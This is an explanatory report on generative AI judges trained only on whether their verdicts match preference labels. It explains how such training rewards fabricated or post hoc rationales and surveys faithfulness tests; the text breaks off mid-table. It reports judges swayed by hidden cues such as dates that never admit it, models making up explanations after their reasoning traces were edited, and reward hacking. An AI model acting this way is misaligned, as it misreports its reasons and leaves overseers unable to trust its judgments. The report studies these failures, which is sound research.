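# Training generative judges on verdicts alone, and the drift of their rationales toward post hoc justification

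## What is a generative judge, and how is it trained on verdicts alone?

A generative judge is a language model that reads a request and two answers to it, writes an assessment, and then names the better answer. Developers use these judges to compare and train language models. Many papers call them "generative reward models" (GenRMs or GRMs).

The need for judges comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving each of its answers a number (the reward) and shifting the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. A short program can supply the reward for a maths problem by checking the final result, or for code by running tests. Most requests can't be checked this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify.

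Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons in place of the missing check. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair, and the mark is the preference label. People are too slow to score every answer in a training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the labels and use it to supply the reward. The model that learns from this reward is the policy. In a cheaper variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model also produces the labels. GPT-4 produced the labels for the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets. Wang and colleagues object that this limits the quality of the data to GPT-4's accuracy as a judge and introduces its bias towards answers like its own.

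### From scores to written assessments

The older kind of reward model is scalar: it takes in a prompt and one answer and puts out a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual training rule, which rests on a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

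$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the chosen answers in the data come out as likely winners. Only the difference between two scores matters.

A reader can't tell from a bare score what produced it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *RM-Bench* with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly states that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and the third keeps that error and adds a clause of padding. A scalar reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. By the formula above, the gap between the first and third scores implies a chance of about 54% that the padded, wrong answer is better than the correct one. Length is the obvious explanation, but nothing in the output can confirm it.

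According to *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers first made generative judges by prompting ordinary chat models to reason before giving a verdict. In 2024 several groups began to fine-tune models on written assessments, favouring those that had led to the right verdict, and in 2025 several papers used reinforcement learning.

Besides being readable, written assessments make it possible to run a judge several times and take a vote. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a scalar model returns the same number however often one runs it, whereas a generative judge can produce different assessments of the same pair. However, Wang and colleagues estimate that a single generative judgment can take more than 100 times as much computing time as a scalar score, which they consider a serious obstacle to using generative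 judges in RLHF.

Writing out reasoning before the verdict seems to help a great deal on problems that have to be worked out, but the benefit is much less clear for ordinary conversation, which accounts for most unverifiable requests. The cleanest comparison is in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), between a reasoning judge and "DirectJudge", which was trained on the same data from the same base model but gives its verdict immediately. On *RewardBench* (2024), a test built from chosen and rejected answers, the larger reasoning judge (32 billion parameters) scored 98.3% in the reasoning category, against 90.9% for DirectJudge. In the difficult chat category, however, it scored 81.1% against 85.1%, and the two models' overall scores differed by less than a point.

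Scalar models are also still in use. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters had the top score, 84.1%. Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% as a prompted judge.

### Thinking trace, rationale and verdict

Suppose a user pastes in a water company's notice about pipe repairs and asks for a summary in under 50 words. Answer A is two plain sentences, 34 words long, and every detail is right. Answer B is 90 words long, with a heading, bold type and five bullet points. It gives Thursday as the day the water comes back, but the notice gives Friday. The preference label marks A as the better answer.

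A judge's output on this pair can have three parts:

- The thinking trace is the working text. Here the judge might count words, look up the date in the notice, lean towards B for a while and then change course. Commercial systems often hide this text from users.
- The rationale is the set of reasons that the judge states for its verdict, for instance that B exceeds the word limit and misstates the day. Papers also call it a critique.
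- The verdict is the choice itself, a single "A" in a fixed format that a program can read.

Some judges don't separate the trace from the rationale. The J1 prompt has the judge write criteria, a comparison and, where useful, a reference answer inside a block marked as thinking, and then the verdict, so the trace and the rationale are the same text. The judges in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, write a longer chain of reasoning that ends in critiques of the two answers, and the researchers examine only those critiques. Two papers that report on the quality of a judge's "reasoning" may therefore mean different texts.

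### How verdict-only training works

Most recent judges learn from a verdict-only reward, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the preference label. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, describe this as the dominant way to train judges. Papers also call it outcome supervision. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model.

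The training program shows the judge a prompt and two answers and samples several complete outputs, or rollouts. Because sampling is random, the rollouts differ in their reasons and sometimes in their verdicts. The program extracts the verdict from each one, compares it with the label, and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. It then standardises the rewards within the group. For rollout $i$ out of $G$, with reward $R_i$, the result is the advantage:

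$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above its group's average. Earlier methods needed a separate network to estimate how well the model would normally do on a given prompt. GRPO uses the group average as that estimate, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

Finally, the program updates the judge. All the tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) in a rollout share the same advantage. The update makes them more probable if that advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep training stable, the program caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and usually also penalizes the judge for drifting far from the starting model.

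Suppose the judge produces four rollouts on the water notice.

| Rollout | Stated reason | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B breaks the word limit and gives the wrong day | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | A has a warmer tone | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | B leaves out the street names (in fact it lists them) | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | B is better organised and more complete | B | 0 | −1.73 |

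The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about +0.58, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73. Rollout 1 identifies the two decisive faults in B, rollout 2 cites a matter of taste, and rollout 3 contains a fabricated claim, but all three receive the same credit. The update therefore makes the false sentence about street names more probable, along with the true one about the word limit. Rollouts 2 and 3 are cases of spurious correctness, in which the verdict is right but the rationale misses or misstates the deciding reason.

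The exact advantages depend on conventions, but the three correct rollouts stay tied under all of them. *OR Else* (2026) mentions that implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation. The sample formula divides by three instead of the four used above, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −1.5. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.25 and −0.75. Others give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict, which doesn't change the standardised advantages because standardising cancels any such shift or stretch of the scale.

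The mix of right and wrong verdicts in the group matters much more. If all four verdicts are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. If two are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is right, it receives +1.73, three times the credit of a correct rollout in the table. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the rollouts agree. If the judge usually gets a pair wrong, a single lucky verdict therefore reinforces whatever reasons came with it unusually strongly.

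### J1, a concrete recipe

J1, from Meta, is a convenient example because its recipe is short and Whitehouse and colleagues describe nearly all of it. The training set holds about 22,000 preference pairs, 17,000 built on real user requests from a collection of chat logs (WildChat) and 5,000 on competition mathematics problems (MATH). No human compared any of the answers. For each chat request, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and then answered that version. The result, a plausible answer to slightly the wrong question, became the rejected answer. For mathematics, the rejected answer is one that fails to reach the known solution. Because the way each pair was built determines its label, the judge's verdict can be checked even when the request itself has no checkable answer.

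Training started from two of Meta's own chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The judge produced five rollouts for each prompt, each receiving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Each pair of answers appeared twice, once in each order, to counter the tendency of judges to favour a position. One variant gave a reward only if the judge was right in both orders. In most versions, the written reasoning settled at around 500 tokens during training.

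Whitehouse and colleagues report that the judge learns to outline criteria, write its own reference answer and re-check the two answers against it. But the prompt asks for criteria, a comparison and a reference answer, so finding them in the judge's output is weak evidence that the reward taught the judge to produce them.

Three other judges from 2025 follow the same pattern with variations, and all three use rewards of +1 and −1. RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes in sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its versions built on ordinary chat models are trained to imitate stronger models before reinforcement learning begins. Reward Reasoning Model (RRM), the reasoning judge in the comparison with DirectJudge, skips that stage but starts from models already trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its training data comes from a pool of about 420,000 pairs. DeepSeek-GRM,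 with 27 billion parameters, writes its own principles for each request and scores every answer from 1 to 10. It is rewarded if the best answer gets the top score.

### The tests, and how J1 did on them

Almost all the evidence on judges comes from a handful of benchmarks, and they measure rather different things.

The original RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. The strongest reward models now score above 95% on it, and Wang and colleagues add that it contains clues that give away the right answer, such as chosen mathematics answers that present their results in a different format from the rejected ones. Its successor, RewardBench 2, is harder and has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing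 yields 25% rather than 50%.

RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, tests whether a judge can tell substance from style. One model wrote both a correct and a faulty answer to each prompt, and Liu and colleagues produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every faulty one gives nine comparisons. The "hard" score covers the comparisons where the faulty answer has the more attractive style. A leading reward model of 2024 got 46.6% of these right, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The water notice is a hard case because the wrong answer is longer and better formatted.

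*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a difficult benchmark of 350 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively right and the other contains a subtle error. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a failure. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% on average.

The fourth test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its first part, PPE-Preference, contains 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. This part measures only agreement with human taste. The second part, PPE-Correctness, uses questions with checkable answers.

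J1's accuracy on these tests, in per cent, compares with that of its untrained starting models as follows:

| Test | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE-Correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE-Preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

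Verdict-only training clearly improves verdicts, on some tests by a wide margin. The exception is the last row, where agreement with human votes rose by less than half a point at 70 billion parameters. Even the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0% on that test. Some of the remaining gap may be due to disagreement among people, since each label is one visitor's vote.

The smaller tests are also noisy. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of the 8B judge with a penalty for wrong verdicts. The penalty should have made no difference if it only replaced a reward of 0 with a negative number and they standardised rewards in the usual way, because standardising would cancel the change. Yet that version scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench, 2.6 lower on RM-Bench and 6.3 lower on a test of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions. Gaps of a few points between two judges therefore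 deserve some caution.

The tests in the table score only the verdicts, not the reasons for them. To check the reasons, researchers mostly use HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset from Nvidia described by Wang and colleagues. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers on general topics, science, code and languages other than English. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and each justified their rating in 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings per pair that agreed best and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart, so the high agreement they report (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) partly reflects the filtering. A verdict-only reward does not use the written justifications.

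## Why does a reward for correct verdicts reinforce bad reasons?

A verdict-only reward is the same whatever the rationale contains. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show this in one line of algebra. Let $r$ be the rationale, $v$ the verdict and $v^*$ the preference label. The reward is 1 if $v = v^*$ and 0 otherwise, so a judge's expected reward on a pair is simply its probability of giving the right verdict. Writing that probability as a sum over all the rationales the judge might produce gives

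$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(v = v^*) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(v = v^* \mid r)$$

A rationale can affect the reward only by making the right verdict more or less likely, because the reward formula has no term for whether the rationale is true. Two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs therefore earn the same average reward, even if one names the decisive fault every time and the other praises the tone of whichever answer it picks.

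Whether rewarding good and bad reasons equally makes rationales worse depends on how often bad reasons lead to right verdicts. They often do when the judge has only two answers to choose from.

### The effect of having only two answers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge produces 1,000 rollouts for the water notice. In 400 of them it finds the decisive faults in answer B (the wrong day and the broken word limit), and 380 of those (95%) reach the right verdict. The other 600 miss the faults, but 390 of them (65%) still reach the right verdict. Of the 770 rewarded rollouts, about 51% have unsound reasons.

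If the task were instead a maths problem with a numerical answer, and unsound working reached the right number only 1% of the time, 380 of the rewarded rollouts would be sound and 6 unsound, so the unsound share would be under 2%. The reward rule is the same in both cases, but unsound reasoning is less likely to produce a correct number than a correct verdict.

The figure of 65% may look high for rollouts that missed the point, but it takes very little to get there. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), which studies the same problem in exam-style questions, models the chance of a right answer from wrong reasoning as a mixture of guessing and leaning. With $n$ options, a weight $\lambda$ on pure guessing, and a probability $s$ that the model's leanings happen to favour the right option, the chance is

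$$\frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,s$$

Suppose half of the 600 rollouts guess between the two answers and are right 50% of the time, while the other half follow a vague preference for A's plainer style and are right 80% of the time. Then 0.25 + 0.40 = 65% of all the verdicts are correct.

The problem predates generative judges. *STaR* (2022) describes an early method of fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. It lists as a limitation that tasks with a high chance of success by luck, such as binary decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and calls filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks an open problem. Developers training models on mathematics usually avoid the problem by dropping multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or by rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer. Wang and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling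 from Natural Language Human Feedback* that neither is possible for pairwise comparisons, because choosing between two answers is the task.

### Mathematics and judging compared

The same researchers measured how often right results come with bad reasoning in mathematics and in judging. For mathematics, they used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's solution with a reference solution and marked both the reasoning and the final answer. For judging, they used the validation set of HelpSteer3. A program checked the verdict, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judge's rationale with the human annotators' rationale.

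In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model, but in judging they were common. Rationales were flawed for 44.24% of the right verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 33.62% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 26.10% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure, while the human critique prefers the first because the second contains historical errors.

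"Flawed" has a narrow meaning here. Under the matching instructions, the grader considers only key arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human rationale names a fatal error, only that error counts. Two arguments match only if they make the same point and favour the same answer. The grader then computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's key arguments that match with the share of the human ones that the judge recovered. In the training reward that the researchers later build on this comparison, a rationale passes if its score is above 0.5. This is fairly strict, since a rationale that names the one fatal error and adds two further key arguments scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

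The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because a mathematical solution only has to be valid, while a rationale has to resemble what a few annotators wrote in 10 to 50 words. A judge that gives a good reason no annotator wrote down counts as flawed. This must explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The grader, Gemini, was itself one of the language models under test. To check its grading, the researchers labelled 49 rationales by hand, and Gemini's F1 scores on key arguments agreed with their labels in 45 cases. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

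The percentages come from finished models, so we can't use them to measure how training affected the rationales. They do give a rough idea of how many unsound rationales would receive a verdict-only reward.

Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed rationales. This follows partly from the matching rule, since an argument for the wrong answer can hardly match a human's argument for the right one. Still, it suggests that a reward of zero rarely penalises a sound rationale, and that most of the errors are rewards of 1 given to flawed rationales.

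### Credit for single sentences

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so good and bad sentences in a rationale get equal credit, just as good and bad rationales do when they reach the same verdict. Over many rollouts, these errors in credit average out for some sentences. A remark with no bearing on the verdict appears equally often in right and wrong rollouts, so its credits and penalties roughly cancel.

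The false claim about the street names is different, because it supports A, the labelled answer, and so tends to appear in rollouts that end in the right verdict. The reward therefore reinforces the claim for supporting A, even though it is false.

This favors surface cues, because they suggest a verdict and are easy to find. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. One answer exceeds 100 characters and never names the product. The other stays within the limit and carries the heading "Under 100 Characters". OpenAI's o3 checked the lengths and identified the missing name. The smaller o3-mini credited the second answer for its heading and emoji, without checking either answer's length. Both models reached the right verdict, but o3 gave three of the four reasons that human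 experts had given, and o3-mini gave none of them.

When the same researchers trained judges on verdicts alone, they saw rationales drift from careful checking towards post hoc justification. They attribute the drift to careful checking correlating only weakly with the reward, which leads the judge to replace laborious verification with easier cues that earn about as much. A simple reward of 1 or 0 doesn't penalise length, though, so the drawback of checking is more likely the risk of error than the extra work. A check takes several steps, any of which can go wrong, and a small model that miscounts characters may do better by trusting the heading.

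### Choosing a criterion and applying it

Hong and colleagues separate a judge's choice of criteria from its application of them. Criterion choice is deciding which standards matter for the request and how much weight each deserves. Application is judging the answers accurately against those standards. On the water notice, a judge that counted every word correctly could still choose B by giving formatting more weight than accuracy, which would be a failure of criterion choice. A judge that rightly put the word limit first but miscounted would have failed in application.

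In mathematics and coding, the criterion is rarely in doubt, so the verdict depends mostly on how the judge applies it, and a verdict-only reward trains that reasonably well. In open-ended conversation, the choice of criterion can settle the verdict, but the reward trains that choice only indirectly, through whether the verdict was correct. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 annotate 102 judgments by a 30-billion-parameter model, the words that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text. The rest of the text receives the same credit. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's outputs less varied as training proceeds, so the judge tries fewer criteria, and training can't reward a criterion that never appears in a rollout.

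Their experiments are consistent with this account. They trained one judge on verdicts alone and another, from the same starting model, to imitate its own behaviour when it could see the annotators' written reasons. The accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter versions, in per cent, was:

| Category | Verdict-only | Trained with annotators' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 84.2 |
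| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0 | 85.7 |

Hong and colleagues class the last three rows as subjective. This is debatable for factuality, which they include because the judge must put accuracy above persuasive presentation. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from spreading one score over the whole text, because the two judges differed in two ways. The second judge received a separate training signal at each of a selected 30% of the tokens it wrote, and it also learned from information that the first never saw.

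### When sound reasons win anyway

There is a serious argument on the other side. Sound reasons lead to right verdicts more often than unsound ones, so a reward for right verdicts should favour them on average, even if it makes many mistakes along the way. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer given correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance given incorrect reasoning, $p$ the share of rollouts that reason correctly, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average advantages are

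$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the average advantage is positive for sound rollouts and negative for unsound ones. In the invented example, where $\alpha$ is 0.95, $\beta$ is 0.65 and $p$ is 0.4, the normalized values are +0.43 and −0.29. So although half of the rewarded rollouts are unsound, the update makes sound reasons more common.

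The same arithmetic looks less reassuring once the unsound rollouts are split into the two kinds that produced the 65%:

| Route to the verdict | Share of rollouts | Right verdicts | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the decisive faults | 40% | 95% | +0.43 |
| Guesses | 30% | 50% | −0.64 |
| Follows a leaning about style | 30% | 80% | +0.07 |

Training strengthens any route that does better than the judge's current average, here 77%. It therefore suppresses guessing but slightly strengthens the leaning about style. In this idealised case, the leaning would stop gaining once the average passed 80%. If the leaning were right as often as careful checking, training would not remove it, and if it were right more often, training would favour it over checking. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this exception, noting that a bias from earlier training can be reinforced if it happens to give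 right answers.

The size of the gap $\alpha-\beta$ also matters. It is 0.30 in the judging example and 0.94 in the numerical one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe this gap as the rate at which a check passes what it should, minus the rate at which it passes what it shouldn't. They note that a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a checking error only if the designer wanted valid reasoning. If the designer did, a verdict check is a very poor check of rationales. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a poor check mainly slows learning while the gap is above zero. At zero the model drifts, and below zero the bad behaviour takes over.

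Training can work despite many random errors in the reward. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi survey, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward reversed on 40% of questions, and it still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A judge's guesses resemble random errors. A preference for long, confident or well-formatted answers is closer to an error the model can learn to trigger, because the judge can apply it to every pair of answers.

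The counterargument should therefore hold best where checking clearly makes a correct verdict more likely and no simple cue predicts the labels nearly as well. Mathematics and code mostly meet these conditions, but ordinary conversation may not. In the comparison of the reasoning judge with DirectJudge, writing out reasons before the verdict brought no gain in the difficult chat category, which suggests that checking has little advantage over simple cues there.

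Even in favourable conditions the correction can stall, because GRPO provides no training signal when every verdict in a group is correct. With five rollouts per prompt, as in J1, a judge that is right 95% of the time on a pair will get all five right in about 77% of groups, whatever reasons it gives. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and used a smaller model to check its reasoning. The share of correct answers backed by correct reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, however, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

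## How can one tell whether a judge's verdict depends on its stated reasons?

Researchers often call a judge's rationale "faithful" or "unfaithful", but the word covers three properties that don't always go together. A rationale is sound if its claims are true and relevant to the request. It supports the verdict if the verdict follows from those claims. The verdict depends on the rationale if a different rationale would have led to a different verdict. A careful reader can assess soundness and support from the text alone, but dependence is a causal relationship inside the judge, and testing for it usually takes an experiment.

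Each property can hold without the other two. The table gives four invented judgments of the water notice. Answer A is short and correct, while answer B is too long and gives the wrong day.

| What the judge writes | What really settles the verdict | Sound | Supports verdict | Load-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is too long and gives the wrong day. Verdict: B | B's bullet points | Yes | No | No |
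| B leaves out the street names (in fact it lists them). Verdict: A | A came first | No | Yes | No |
| B includes a phone number, and so does A (neither does). Verdict: A | The rationale mentions A last | No | No | Yes |
| B is too long and gives the wrong day. Verdict: A | A came first | Yes | Yes | No |

A rationale is a post hoc justification when it defends a verdict that something else determined. Both judges that chose A because it came first gave post hoc justifications, even though one of them wrote a rationale that no reader could fault. The judge that criticises B and then picks B is incoherent, because its rationale doesn't defend its verdict. The judge that miscounts A as 54 words and rejects it for that reason has made a factual error, but its verdict does depend on its stated reason.

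Sun and colleagues define the first two properties exactly. For soundness, they split the rationale into single claims and check each one against the evidence and the claims it builds on, so a conclusion never scores higher than its weakest premise. For support, they give each criterion $k$ a weight $\omega_k$ and work out the range in which the rationale places the comparison, on a scale from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). The support for a verdict of A is the worst case, $\sum_k \omega_k L_k$, where $L_k$ is the lower end of the range for criterion $k$.

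Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5, the word limit 0.3 and layout 0.2. A rationale that establishes only that B has the wrong day might put accuracy at 0.8 or higher and leave the other two criteria open, so the sum is at worst 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.20 = −0.10. The verdict could still be wrong if B won on everything else. If the judge also establishes that B breaks the word limit, again at 0.8 or higher, the sum is at least 0.40 + 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.44, and A wins regardless of layout. A third score, coverage, measures how many of the important issues the rationale addresses. Computing these scores doesn't require changing the rationale and rerunning the judge, so a post hoc justification can score perfectly on all of them.

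The terms in this field are easy to misread. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses "causality" for whether each step of a solution follows logically from the steps before it, which this report calls support. Its results also give a reason for caution about using language models to check soundness. When the researchers replaced one step in a correct mathematical solution with an illogical one, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the replacements but also flagged 29.6% of the correct steps. OpenAI's o4-mini did better, catching 92.0% of the replacements and flagging 10.4% of the correct steps. All three models tested greatly overrated incomplete solutions, giving average completeness scores of around 3 out of 4 even after the researchers had deleted 70% of the middle steps.

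### What the tests can show

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) traces the causal tests to 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues planted cues that changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. Lanham and colleagues corrupted the reasoning to see whether the answer changed.

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short and ask for a verdict. If the judge picks A as reliably after one sentence as after ten, the other nine probably made no difference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that verdicts on easy comparisons generally became less consistent when judges wrote no reasons at all. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less stable, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

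If a verdict stays the same when the reasons are cut, this only suggests that it doesn't depend on them. The judge may normally use its reasons but be able to reach the same verdict without them. A verdict reached early can also still depend on the reasons. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examines a fact-checking model that fills in all parts of its output gradually instead of writing from left to right. The model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, yet the verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in place and had the model write the justification around it, the justification contradicted the verdict in 44% of cases, supported it with bad logic in 37%, and supported it with invented facts in 13%.

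Editing the stated reasons is a more direct test. An experimenter could replace "B gives the wrong day" with "both answers give the right day", let the judge finish, and see whether the verdict changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein normally appears in over 99% of the answers. The researchers inserted a sentence into the thinking trace saying to avoid Einstein, with either a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name) or an absurd one (hatred of humans). Across 50 such requests, DeepSeek-R1 then included the expected item in 44% of answers with the mild reasons and 26% with the absurd ones. Two Qwen3 models included it in 7% to 14%.

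Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the reason was absurd, DeepSeek-R1 gave the real cause in 5.1% of cases, the larger Qwen3 model in 17.9% and the smaller one in 1.0%. Otherwise, they mostly made up respectable explanations. The models' answers depended on the thinking trace here, but not on the explanation that a user would read. This is a good reason to test the trace and the rationale separately in judges with a hidden trace.

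A planted sentence such as "NO Einstein" is close to a command, so the experiment shows that text in the trace can steer the model, but not necessarily that the model's own reasoning usually does. If an edit changes nothing, the model may have ignored the text or may have read it and spotted the error. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) counts both as a lack of causal influence if the model's new reasoning and answer reach the same conclusions as before. Han and colleagues planted subtly flawed arguments in the reasoning of 12 open models and classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. But they also require the reasoning, explanation and answer to agree with one another, and most of the unfaithful outputs failed that requirement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often reasoning is post hoc.

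A cue test adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as a note that an expert wrote B, without editing the rationale. The experimenter then checks whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the note. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tried this on six judges, using 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. For example, they labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels and compared how often the judge chose the first answer. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points towards the "2025" answer. On the creative pairs, Claude 3 Haiku's shifted by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the dates in any of its rationales.

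A rationale can also mention a cue that had no discernible influence. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on the factual pairs, although swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Across all cues, the judges' choices shifted more on creative texts than on factual ones (23 points against 18 on average), and their rationales mentioned the cues less often (2% against 10%). This fits the earlier argument that judges rely more on surface cues where the right criterion is open to debate.

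A cue test can only expose influences that the experimenter thought of, so passing it doesn't show that the verdict depends on the stated rationale. The prompt in this experiment also asks for the choice before the reason, and a language model that writes from left to right can't base its choice on a reason it hasn't written yet. The results are good evidence that explanations written after a choice are unreliable, but they don't transfer directly to a judge like J1, which reasons first.

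Finally, researchers can compare the judge's reasons with those of human annotators, for instance by measuring rationale consistency, the share of the annotators' reasons that the judge recovers. A high score is evidence that the judge's reasons are sound, but not that they caused the verdict, because a judge that always picks the first answer and then writes the annotators' reasons would also score perfectly.

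### Labels on near-identical summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports the most detailed cue experiment on judges. It uses a new set of 1,000 summaries of texts on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. In the main experiments, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so the right verdict for most pairs is "Tie", an option the judges had.

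Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the pairs under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of a traditional summarising program. (For pairs of paraphrases, the second label is of course false.)
- Flip: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
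- Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the true ones and may revise its verdict.

The researchers measured the shift in verdicts against the Blind condition. Their main score is the movement towards the answer the label favours, divided by all movement, including movement into ties. The score doesn't measure the size of the shift, so the raw counts are more informative. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 decisions when the prompt asked only for a verdict and a short explanation. None of them answered "Tie". The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed in Reveal-After.

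| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
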